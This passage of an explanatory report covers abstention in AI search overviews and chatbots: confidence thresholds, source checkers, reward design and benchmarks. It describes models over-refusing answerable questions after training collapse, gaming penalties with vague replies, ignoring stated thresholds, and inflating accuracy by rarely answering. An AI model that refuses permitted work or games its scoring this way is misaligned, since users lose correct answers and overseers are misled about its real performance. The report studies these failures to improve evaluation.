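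These were small, older models giving short answers, so the effect may be weaker in Gemini 3. But the result is a good reason to set an overview's confidence threshold by testing the model with the retrieved pages included, rather than without them. A company should also test what happens when those pages are useless.

### Checking claims against their sources

A separate checker splits the draft into claims and tests whether the retrieved pages support each one. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the confidence of the model that wrote the draft. It also identifies which claims lack support, so the system can delete one sentence and keep the others.

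Soudani and colleagues combined such a checker, MiniCheck, with the usual confidence signals. The combined score depended mostly on how well the page supported the answer. On a set of real Google search questions, the combination raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76.

That improvement is real but limited, and it may not carry over to long answers. The audit of health overviews found almost no link between support and quality, partly because a checker can't detect what a summary leaves out. Soudani and colleagues also base their method on the assumptions that the retrieved pages are true and don't contradict each other, neither of which is safe on the open web.

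Checkers also make mistakes. A strict one will withhold good claims. The health audit's grader, for example, rejected statements that a person considered supported. A checker built on the model that wrote the draft may repeat that model's misreading of a page, which is another reason to use a different model.

### Do the pages contain enough to answer?

A system can also test the pages it has retrieved before it writes an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines pages as sufficient if someone could work out a plausible answer from them, so being on the right topic is not enough. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a page that mentions only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The page becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

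The test needs only the question and the pages, so a search engine could run it on a query it has never seen. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. A smaller and cheaper model matched them on 88%.

Staying silent whenever the pages are insufficient would remove many good answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient pages. Sometimes the models could answer without the pages, sometimes the pages supplied the one fact they were missing, and sometimes a yes-or-no question let them guess. When the pages were sufficient, the models still sometimes failed to answer correctly, usually by giving a wrong answer rather than declining.

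Joren and colleagues therefore combined the test with the model's own confidence in a simple formula that predicted errors, and used a threshold on the result to decide when the system should answer. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, this raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points when the system answered about 70% of questions. Gains were smaller on some other tests, and a weaker model that got most of its questions wrong did not improve.

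A correct answer from the model's training is still useful to a chatbot user, but an overview should leave it out if the linked pages don't support it.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods use a sample of past queries with known answers to set a threshold on the confidence score, and this threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the system will then have to stay silent more often to meet its target.

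Geifman and El-Yaniv's closely related method shows how this works. A company picks a target, such as no more than 1% of answers wrong, and sorts the sample by confidence. It tries a threshold, counts the errors among the answers above it, and calculates the highest true error rate that is reasonably consistent with that count. If this rate is below the target, the company tries a lower threshold so that the system answers more queries; otherwise, it tries a higher one.

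In one test, the target error rate was 1%, and the method had at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of picking a threshold that missed it. The system then classified 79% of new images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

A strict error target takes a lot of evidence to confirm. If a system answers 100 test questions without an error, its true error rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 answers with no errors, or about 470 with one. These figures assume a single threshold chosen in advance, and trying several takes more data. To confirm a 1% limit for answers about drug doses, experts would have to check hundreds of drug answers, even if the system had done well on questions about films.

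The guarantee depends on new queries resembling the sample, as if the sample had been drawn at random from all the queries, old and new. Search traffic doesn't meet this condition. A news event brings questions that nobody asked last month, a new model changes the answers, and scammers plant new pages. Rabanser and Papernot treat such changes as a separate source of error that needs its own remedy.

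A guarantee about the average error rate can also hide a high error rate on one topic. Suppose 95% of a system's answers are about films, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% are about drugs, with an error rate of 10%. The overall rate is just under 1%, so the system meets a 1% target. If drug questions rise to 20% of answers during an epidemic, the overall rate rises to 2.4%, even though the system hasn't changed.

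A company can reduce these problems by setting a separate threshold for each high-risk subject and regularly drawing a new sample, but last month's data can't guarantee how the system will perform on next week's searches.

### Do models follow a threshold when told to?

The simplest way to apply a threshold is to tell the model, "Answer only if you are more than 80% sure." Kumaran and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, using 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA rewritten as multiple choice.

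Each model first answered every question without the option to decline, which gave a measure of its confidence. The models then got the same questions with an option to decline and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 57% of them.

| GPT-4o, per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| Could decline | 300 | 134 | 566 |

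The system's accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%. Declining to answer the others prevented 229 wrong answers but also 337 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good.

The researchers also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They identified a pattern of internal activity that differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it while the model ran. Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7% at the highest. This is strong evidence that the model's confidence influences whether it declines, rather than merely correlating with it.

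The final test gave the models explicit confidence thresholds from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the number literally. When its confidence was 80%, it declined about half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%, although applying that threshold literally would have meant answering. Raising the threshold by 10 points increased its accuracy on the questions it answered by about 1 point.

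The models also differed widely. DeepSeek gave its own confidence and the stated threshold almost equal weight, while GPT-4o gave its confidence nearly twice as much weight as the threshold. Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions under the original instruction until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that worked best. A company that relied on such an instruction would have to retest it whenever it changed the model or the wording.

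Models may also ignore a stated penalty for wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found this even in newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, when the penalty was 100 times the reward for a right answer.

The two results are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models the threshold, while Wang and colleagues left them to work it out from the penalty. Loosely following a stated threshold is easier than working one out and then acting on it.

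Applying the threshold outside the model avoids both problems, but it can't fix a poor confidence score. When Wang and colleagues applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models improved, but at high penalties none scored above zero, which is what a system would get for answering nothing.

### Three places to check a search overview

A search engine can check for signs of error before it writes an overview, after it retrieves pages, and once it has a draft. The table lists warning signs that may have been available in some of the documented failures.

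| Search | In the query | In the pages | In the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "disregard" | Probably wants a definition | None | No page supports "Message disregarded" |
| How many rocks to eat | Odd premise | Hardly any serious source | None: it matches the satire |
| Meaning of an invented saying | None | The saying appears nowhere | No page supports the explanation |
| Normal range for a liver test | Depends on age and sex | Ranges may differ | None, if it copies a general range |
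| A publisher's name and "scam" | Invites an accusation | None connects the publisher with the scams | No page supports the accusation |
| The man posing as a footballer | Little-known person | Mostly his own profiles | None |

No single check covers every row. For example, the rock question would pass the test for sufficient context, because the satirical page contains a number that is a plausible answer.

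Before writing an answer, a system can check whether the query has an answer at all, whether the answer depends on facts about the searcher, and how much harm an error could do. It can also predict whether the model is likely to succeed. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. On maths questions, one model scored 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Untrained methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57, and semantic entropy, computed from five complete answers, scored 0.75.

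The same model scored only 0.64 on science questions. The check also predicts what a model can solve, not whether the web has good information, so a search engine would need to train the check on its own successes and failures.

After retrieval, the system can check whether the pages it found contain enough to answer the question, count the independent sources and look for conflicts, such as the two dates for Bob Marley's museum. It can then decide whether to answer in full, hedge or show only the links.

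The last check, run on the draft answer, compares each claim with the source pages and removes the unsupported ones. It should also look for missing warnings, which requires a list of what an answer on that subject must include. For a question about a drug, the list might include symptoms that require urgent help.

Cost limits how many of these checks a company can run. The model in Yang and colleagues' maths test used about 151 tokens per question to make its decision. At Google's volume of roughly 570 million searches an hour, the decisions alone would take 86 billion tokens an hour. Yang and colleagues found that the models did about as well when they stated the decision first, so a system could stop them there and save most of the tokens. A small classifier would cost even less.

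Starting with the checks that use the least compute helps, because each check reduces the number of searches that reach the next. In an invented example, the query check uses 1 unit of compute, the page check 5, writing a draft 50 and checking the draft 20. Of 1,000 searches, 400 pass the query check, and 200 of those pass the page check.

| Step | Searches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Query check | 1,000 | 1,000 |
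| Page check | 400 | 2,000 |
| Writing a draft | 200 | 10,000 |
| Draft check | 200 | 4,000 |
| **Total** | | **17,000** |

Writing and checking a draft for every search would cost 70,000. Generating nine more drafts for each of the 200 remaining searches, to see whether the drafts agree, would add 90,000. Limiting the extra drafts to the 20 searches where an error could do the most harm would add 9,000, which is much easier to justify.

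Popular searches take less work to check because the system can store a checked overview and reuse it until the pages change, which it can't do for rare searches.

Checks also take time. The links can load immediately while the system works on the overview, so a searcher who wants a website doesn't have to wait. But if the page displays the overview as the model writes it, the searcher can read it before the system checks the finished draft. For a medical question, waiting a few seconds for a checked answer is clearly better than reading a wrong one that then disappears.

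### When the sources agree and are wrong

The hardest error to detect is a false claim that appears on every page the system retrieves. The pages contain enough information for an answer, the draft matches them, repeated drafts agree and the token probabilities are high, so every signal based on those pages favours showing the answer.

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose three websites each have a 20% chance of being wrong about a fact, and any that are wrong give the same wrong answer. If they researched it separately and all agree, the chance that they are wrong is only 1.5%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 20%. A system that counts the copies as separate sources will be far too confident in the answer.

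Looking for copies is therefore more useful than retrieving more pages. A system can check whether pages share wording, cite the same original or belong to the same person, as the supposed footballer's profiles did. A shared source is harder to detect when a mistake has spread through many independently written pages and nobody remembers where it began.

The system can also prompt the model with the same question but without the web pages. A different answer is a reason to check further, although the model may just be out of date. A matching answer is limited evidence of correctness, because the model probably learned from many of the same websites. A second model has the same limitations, even if it makes different mistakes without the pages.

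The system should first check an authoritative source, such as a team's roster, if one exists. Otherwise, it should name the source of the claim, because a suspicious reader learns much more from "his Instagram profile describes him as a 49ers player" than from "he is a 49ers player".

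## How can a model be trained to stay silent at the right times?

Language models guess partly because most of their tests reward guessing. The usual grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that saying "I don't know" is never the best choice under this grading, however unsure the model is. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random is right about once in 365 attempts, so on average it scores higher than a model that says "I don't know".

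Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing useful. Human feedback can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones.

### Scoring wrong answers below silence

Kalai and colleagues propose a score that depends on the confidence threshold, t:

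- 1 for a right answer;
- 0 for "I don't know";
- −t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer.

As with the earlier rule, answering then beats silence on average only when the model's chance of being right is above t.

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 67% | about 2 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

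In the earlier example of one system in two products, the penalty would be 9 for the overview and 2 for the chatbot. A draft with an 85% chance of being right would therefore average −0.50 as an overview and +0.55 as a chat reply.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a 2024 method that researchers now use mainly as a baseline, trains a model on examples of what it doesn't know. For *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version in which the model attempted each training question 256 times. If every attempt was wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the edited data.

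This made Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, abstain far too often when it had to answer from memory. Its wrong answers fell from 61 to 11 per 100 questions, but its right answers also fell, from 23 to 10.

The labels are also too crude for a 90% threshold. A question that the model gets right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 256 attempts, which is enough for it to count as known. As *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, the labels also describe only one version of the model. A company would therefore have to collect them again after each upgrade.

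### Reinforcement learning with a reward for silence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the above-average replies more likely. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model has a more than 50% chance of being right.

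One method scores a right answer 1, silence 0 and a wrong answer −1, then reinforces replies that score above the average for their question. If some replies to a question are wrong and the rest are silent, silence is above average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on similar questions. If two replies are right, one is wrong and one is silent, the average is 0.25, so the model becomes less likely to abstain. If the reward measures only accuracy, silence scores the same as a wrong answer, and the model soon stops abstaining.

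The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B when it had retrieved pages to work from, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with accuracy-only training, TruthRL removed 29 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 8 right ones, a very good trade in almost any product. But only about 70% of the answers it gave were right, which would score slightly better than silence with the chatbot's penalty of 2 and far worse with the overview's penalty of 9. The model was small and the questions were hard, so the models behind today's overviews should do better. Even so, a reward built for a 50% threshold is the wrong one for an overview.

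The best deployed example of an unrequested feature trained to stay silent is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit in a code editor and shows it as a suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer doesn't accept, and 0 for showing nothing. With these rewards, the model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also accounts for things like the size of the suggestion. The threshold can be this low because ignoring a bad suggestion takes only a moment.

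The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

### When the penalty silences everything

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could get full marks by declining every question, but accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper's explanation is that keeping confident right answers is the easiest way for the model to raise its score without changing its behaviour much.

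Developers often enforce this with an anchor, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the anchor can fail. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering across 500 easy test questions fell from 100% to less than 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

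Training on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the model kept answering the easy ones. Their explanation is that the decision to answer depends partly on a general tendency shared by all questions, so penalties on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones.

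Recovery is then very slow, because both the reward signal and the anchor's pull are proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.001 when P is 0.1%. A model that never answers never receives the reward that answering would have earned. A larger Qwen model collapsed just as fast and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. *KARL* (2026) also reports that a fixed reward of this kind can cause too much abstention early in training, and calls the collapse irreversible.

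If training teaches a model to stop answering altogether, a company could easily mistake this for progress, because the model's average score rises. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, a model that answers every question and is right half the time averages −4 per question. It would raise that average to 0 by never answering.

Che and colleagues also found that a common training method can cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. The method divides each score by the spread of scores in its group, so that all questions have a similar influence. Suppose seven of eight replies are silent and the eighth is wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 makes the spread nine times as large, so the wrong answer still gets −2.65 after the division. A single right answer among seven silent replies gets +2.65. Once the model rarely answers, training therefore pushes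 it towards a 50% threshold, whatever threshold its makers intended.

One possible remedy is to vary the reward for silence from question to question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with AI agents that search the web, sets this reward at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right, and adjusts it when the model refuses too often or too rarely. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the threshold for answering is again about 50%.

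Changing the reward for silence may not give developers much control over when a model answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that it gives "direct and effective control" over the tradeoff between accuracy and errors. Zhang and colleagues found otherwise when they retrained three models on three sets of questions, setting TruthRL's reward for silence at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In theory, these rewards should teach a model to answer only when its confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. A company should therefore measure the confidence threshold its model has actually learned.

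### Training confidence and leaving silence for later

Che and colleagues' own remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence. The system abstains only after training, by applying a threshold to the reported number. Their reward is

α × (1 if right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (outcome − confidence)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on accuracy. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is best on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

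Scoring a model only on its confidence would reward deliberate wrong answers. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and says so, it earns 0.79 on average for confidence. If it deliberately answers wrong and reports 0% confidence, it earns 1. When a correct answer adds 2 points (α = 2), the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate mistake still earns 1, so the model does better by trying to answer correctly.

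In Che and colleagues' tests, this reward raised the small model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the larger model ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activity, not from anything it wrote. Training a model to state its confidence in words can go badly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, another open model, to do this. Two of the three trained versions gave a confidence of 29% for almost every answer, so a threshold could hardly separate one answer from another. The same training went better on Qwen2.5-7B.

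### A separate selector

Another approach is to train a second component to decide which answers to show, leaving the answering model unchanged. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, from October 2026, compares this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B.

In the simplest version, a calibrated filter, the original model judged whether its own answer was true, and the researchers used 500 questions with known answers to convert that judgement into a probability. The learned selector was a copy of the model with a small add-on trained on 8,000 answers (four for each of 2,000 trivia questions), each marked right or wrong.

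The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. A model that always stays silent scores 0. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, and NQ-Open consists of real Google searches.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.1412 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.2786 |
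| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.0091 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.0225 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.0242 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.0425 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.0120 |

On trivia, the selector answered more questions than the filter and got fewer of them wrong. Training three selectors took less than two hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24 hours.

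On real searches, the selector no longer did better than staying silent. It still beat the filter, but at the 65% threshold, 46% of its answers were wrong, when at most 35% should have been. This is probably because the researchers had set its probabilities using trivia questions and didn't adjust them for real searches.

The grading was also too harsh because it accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. A person reviewed 62 responses marked wrong and found that 40 were right. Correcting these brought the selector's score on real searches to about −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether the selector did better or worse than staying silent.

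The reinforcement learning results varied too widely between runs to be conclusive. This is weak evidence against the method, because each run trained on only 504 questions.

### Does learning to abstain add anything?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models need any training in abstention. They trained a model only to answer correctly, then used a separate confidence score to choose which answers to show.

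They compared methods at the same coverage, the share of questions answered, which matters because a model can reduce its errors just by answering fewer questions. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might do just as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

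Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions that models trained with TruthRL declined to answer were ones the original models had got wrong. For a filter based on semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers and needs no training, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL still had an advantage because its training also made the models' answers more accurate.

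Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy and then added a filter that read their internal activity. At the same coverage, this combination's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of the advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and the combination did slightly worse on average on the other two. The two methods seem about equally accurate, but a company can adjust the filter's threshold at any time, while changing how often a TruthRL model answers means retraining it, with uncertain results.

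Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals worse, so the filter has to be refitted afterwards. For overviews, the most important gap in Zhang and colleagues' evidence is that they tested only questions answered from memory. They name testing answers written from retrieved pages as a next step.

### One model for search and chat

A model's default confidence threshold may suit neither an overview nor a chatbot. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that Gemma 3 27B, when given no threshold, answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. The chatbot in the example needs a threshold of 67%, and the overview needs one of 90%.

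The most convenient solution would be to state the threshold in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues favour this for tests, because one model could then be the best at every threshold. Models not trained for this follow such instructions loosely at best, and training has not reliably fixed that. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that was trained with a random threshold in each prompt but still refused about equally often whatever the threshold.

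*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes a more direct attempt. The training data for OLMo 3 repeated the same question at confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%, with a different correct behaviour at each. The trained model then answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, even though a lower threshold should have made it answer more. After training on four thresholds, the model did answer more at lower thresholds, but it still didn't match its training rule well at thresholds it hadn't seen.

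The learned caution was also fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions the model answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90%. The prompt for an overview very probably includes a similar instruction.

A company could instead train a separate model for each penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained this way currently outperform a single model that has to adapt to different penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that these models also beat an external threshold when the penalty was high, which favours using them for overviews about medicines. However, the company would have to train, test and update another model for every new penalty.

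With a gate outside the model, both products can share one answering model and one confidence score. Each product has its own threshold, which the company can change or vary by topic without retraining.

The gate still needs graded examples from each product. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a gate calibrated on trivia did worse at a 75% threshold than always staying silent when it was used on a question set that included more obscure subjects. A gate for OLMo 3 also did worse than always staying silent when calibrated on 100 graded questions, but did better when calibrated on 200. Chat messages are longer and more personal than searches, so a gate calibrated on one shouldn't be trusted on the other.

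For most companies, the external gate looks like the best choice, with a specialist model for subjects where errors have serious consequences. But a gate can only show or block a finished draft. It can't turn an answer about liver tests into a question about the patient's age, so the model has to learn to ask such questions some other way.

### A training set of paired queries

A company could teach the model these differences with a training set in which every query appears twice, once as a search that could bring up an overview and once as a chat message. Nobody seems to have published such a set. The closest published work pairs the same question with different thresholds rather than different products.

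| Query | What the system knows | As an overview | As a chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long cooked rice keeps | Several independent food-safety pages agree | Answer | Answer |
| The year a small museum opened | 85% chance of being right | Links only | Answer and name the source |
| Normal range for a liver test | It depends on age and sex | Explain what it depends on, without figures | Ask for age and sex |
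| "forget" | It could be a word to define or an instruction | Nothing, since a dictionary box is enough | Ask what to forget |
| Whether a named publisher is a scam | No page supports the accusation | Leave out the accusation | Leave out the accusation |
| Crushing chest pain | Possible emergency | Say to call an ambulance | Say to call an ambulance |

To build the set, the company would have the model write several drafts for each query from the retrieved pages and have people grade a sample. The share of correct drafts is an estimate of the model's chance of being right on that query. That estimate and each product's penalty then determine whether the model should answer.

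In many pairs, the model should behave the same way in both products. In the earlier example of 1,000 queries, both products should answer 600 and neither should answer 100, so only 300 pairs would differ. If the set contained only those 300, the model could learn to stay silent in every overview and answer in every chat. In a few pairs, the overview should give a general answer and the chatbot should be more cautious, because the person in the chat has listed their own medicines and is about to act on the reply.

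The prompts should also vary in wording, because one sentence about brevity easily undid OLMo 3's training. Even then, the pairs are better for teaching what kind of reply fits each product than for teaching an exact threshold, which the gate can enforce more reliably.

### How the training can go wrong

The most likely failure is that the model abstains too often. The version of OLMo 3 trained on two thresholds withheld 94% to 95% of the right answers that the original model had given with an estimated chance of being correct above 75%. At the 90% threshold, answering was the correct behaviour in only 3.3% of its training examples, so those examples mostly trained it to abstain. A team that judges an overview model by its error rate alone would count this as a success, so it also needs to track how many good answers the model withholds.

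A model can also learn to avoid the penalty by answering vaguely. If asked when a museum opened, it could reply that the museum "dates from the later twentieth century". A grader might mark that as right, for 1 point, or as an abstention, for 0, and either is better than −9 for the wrong year. This is a risk because graders often have to interpret such replies. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the grader counted about 20% of replies from 12 small models as abstentions, but more than a third of those didn't openly decline in their first sentence.

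A less specific answer can be evasive, but it can also be useful. Kalai and colleagues would prefer "sometime in autumn" to a wrong birthday stated confidently. The grader should therefore check whether the reply would help the person who typed the query, and give no credit for a true statement that wouldn't help.

A model can also learn to stay silent based on the topic instead of its uncertainty. If "I don't know" is the correct reply to most drug questions in the training data, the model may learn to decline any question that mentions a drug, even ones it could answer. OLMo 3 seems to have learned something similar. It chose which questions to skip no better than a rule based on how often other models got them right, so it had probably learned which questions are generally hard rather than which ones it was likely to get wrong itself. Each topic in the training set should include both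 questions to answer and questions to decline. A company that wants silence on a whole topic can enforce it with a separate rule.

Rewards based on engagement can teach a model to answer when it should stay silent. Suppose a search company copied the code editor's reward, giving 0.75 when a reader accepts an overview and −0.25 when they don't, and readers accepted 80% of overviews whether they were right or wrong. An overview would earn 0.55 on average and silence would earn 0, so the model would learn to answer everything. The reward works better for code because programmers can often see that a suggestion isn't what they wanted. For overviews, the reward has to be based on grading the answers for correctness.

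## How should silence and hedging be tested?

The outside audits of AI Overviews graded only the overviews that Google showed. When a search brought up no overview, the auditors couldn't see whether the system had drafted an answer or whether that draft was right, so they couldn't count the correct answers it withheld.

Accuracy figures are hard to interpret when a system can choose not to answer. Suppose a search engine receives 1,000 queries, shows overviews for 200 of them and gets 170 right, which is 85%. A year later, its accuracy is 91%. The model may have improved and now get 182 of the 200 right. Or the same model may show only 100 overviews and get 91 right, because its makers raised the confidence threshold. Readers gain 12 right answers in the first case and lose 79 in the second. Anyone who publishes an accuracy figure should therefore also publish coverage, the share of queries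 the system answers.

The rise from 85% to 91% in Oumi's audit has this problem. The newer model was probably better, but Oumi retried searches that produced no overview, which would have hidden part of any fall in coverage.

### Accurate because it rarely answers

Accuracy can be misleading without coverage, as results from recent models show. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January and September 2026. The models answered from memory, once without and once with an "I don't know" option.

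| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Share answered when it could decline | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 12.6% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 15.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 17.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 36.3% | 52.2% |

OpenAI could truthfully advertise GPT-6 Astra as 98% accurate on this test, although the model answered fewer than one question in 25. Some of its 53.8% score must have been luck, since each question had four options. If it guessed at random whenever it lacked the answer, it had the answer to about 38% of the questions and withheld roughly nine in ten of those answers. This estimate is rough because a model can also have partial knowledge of an answer.

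*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents that study satellite images, gives a less extreme example. On questions that needed a map, GPT-6 Astra declined 58.5% of the time and was right in 98.0% of its answers. GPT-6 Sol declined 8.1% of the time and was right in 77.9% of its answers. Per 100 questions, Astra gave about 41 right answers and 1 wrong one, while Sol gave about 72 right and 20 wrong. Sol is the better choice unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of a right one.

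Some of Astra's silence was unnecessary. It declined to answer 25 of the test's recognition questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those right every time. When Astra declined a recognition question, it had usually not looked at an image.

### Tests with unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of abstention, combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some of these have no known answer, rest on a false premise or have an answer that has changed since the model was trained. Others are subjective, unclear or missing necessary facts. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

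The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. A caveat or a partial answer counts as abstaining, so the score covers hedges as well as silence. A small language model graded the answers, and its grades matched people's 88% of the time.

A model that never answered anything would get a perfect recall score. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that the test also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by abstaining indiscriminately. But this works only if evaluators also report the results for those questions. Kirichenko and colleagues calculated them but focused on recall because models at the time seldom abstained when they shouldn't, which is no longer a safe assumption after GPT-6 Astra's results.

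Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested whether models abstain on the right questions. They gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. Then they replaced the correct answer with another wrong one and asked again. Abstention should have risen sharply, but it rose by only 5 percentage points on average.

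| Model | Abstained with the right answer available | Abstained with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable. This may be partly because the models had little knowledge of the Arctic, since removing the right answer makes no difference to a model that could not have identified it. Also, no Arctic expert checked the questions. Still, the models differed far more in how often they abstained than in how well they adjusted to the missing answer.

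A model can abstain at the right rate and still abstain on the wrong questions. Yang and colleagues trained a model that chose to attempt 82.4% of maths questions, almost the same as the 81.8% it could solve, but it made the wrong choice on about a fifth of the questions.

### Tests closer to search

Overviews draw on retrieved pages, but few abstention tests include any. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses pages from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. It gives models the wiki as it stood in March 2025, then asks 300 questions about things that appeared in it later, such as the strength of copper horse armour, and 700 questions that the older pages do answer.

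A model passed an unanswerable question only if it replied that it lacked the information. Replying that copper horse armour doesn't exist counted as a failure, because the model lacked the information to support that claim. Google's overview about Yo-Yo Ma and the hall of fame contained a similar error.

The results are averages over 27 models, some of which ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

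| What the model could use | Correctly abstained | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search of the wiki | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

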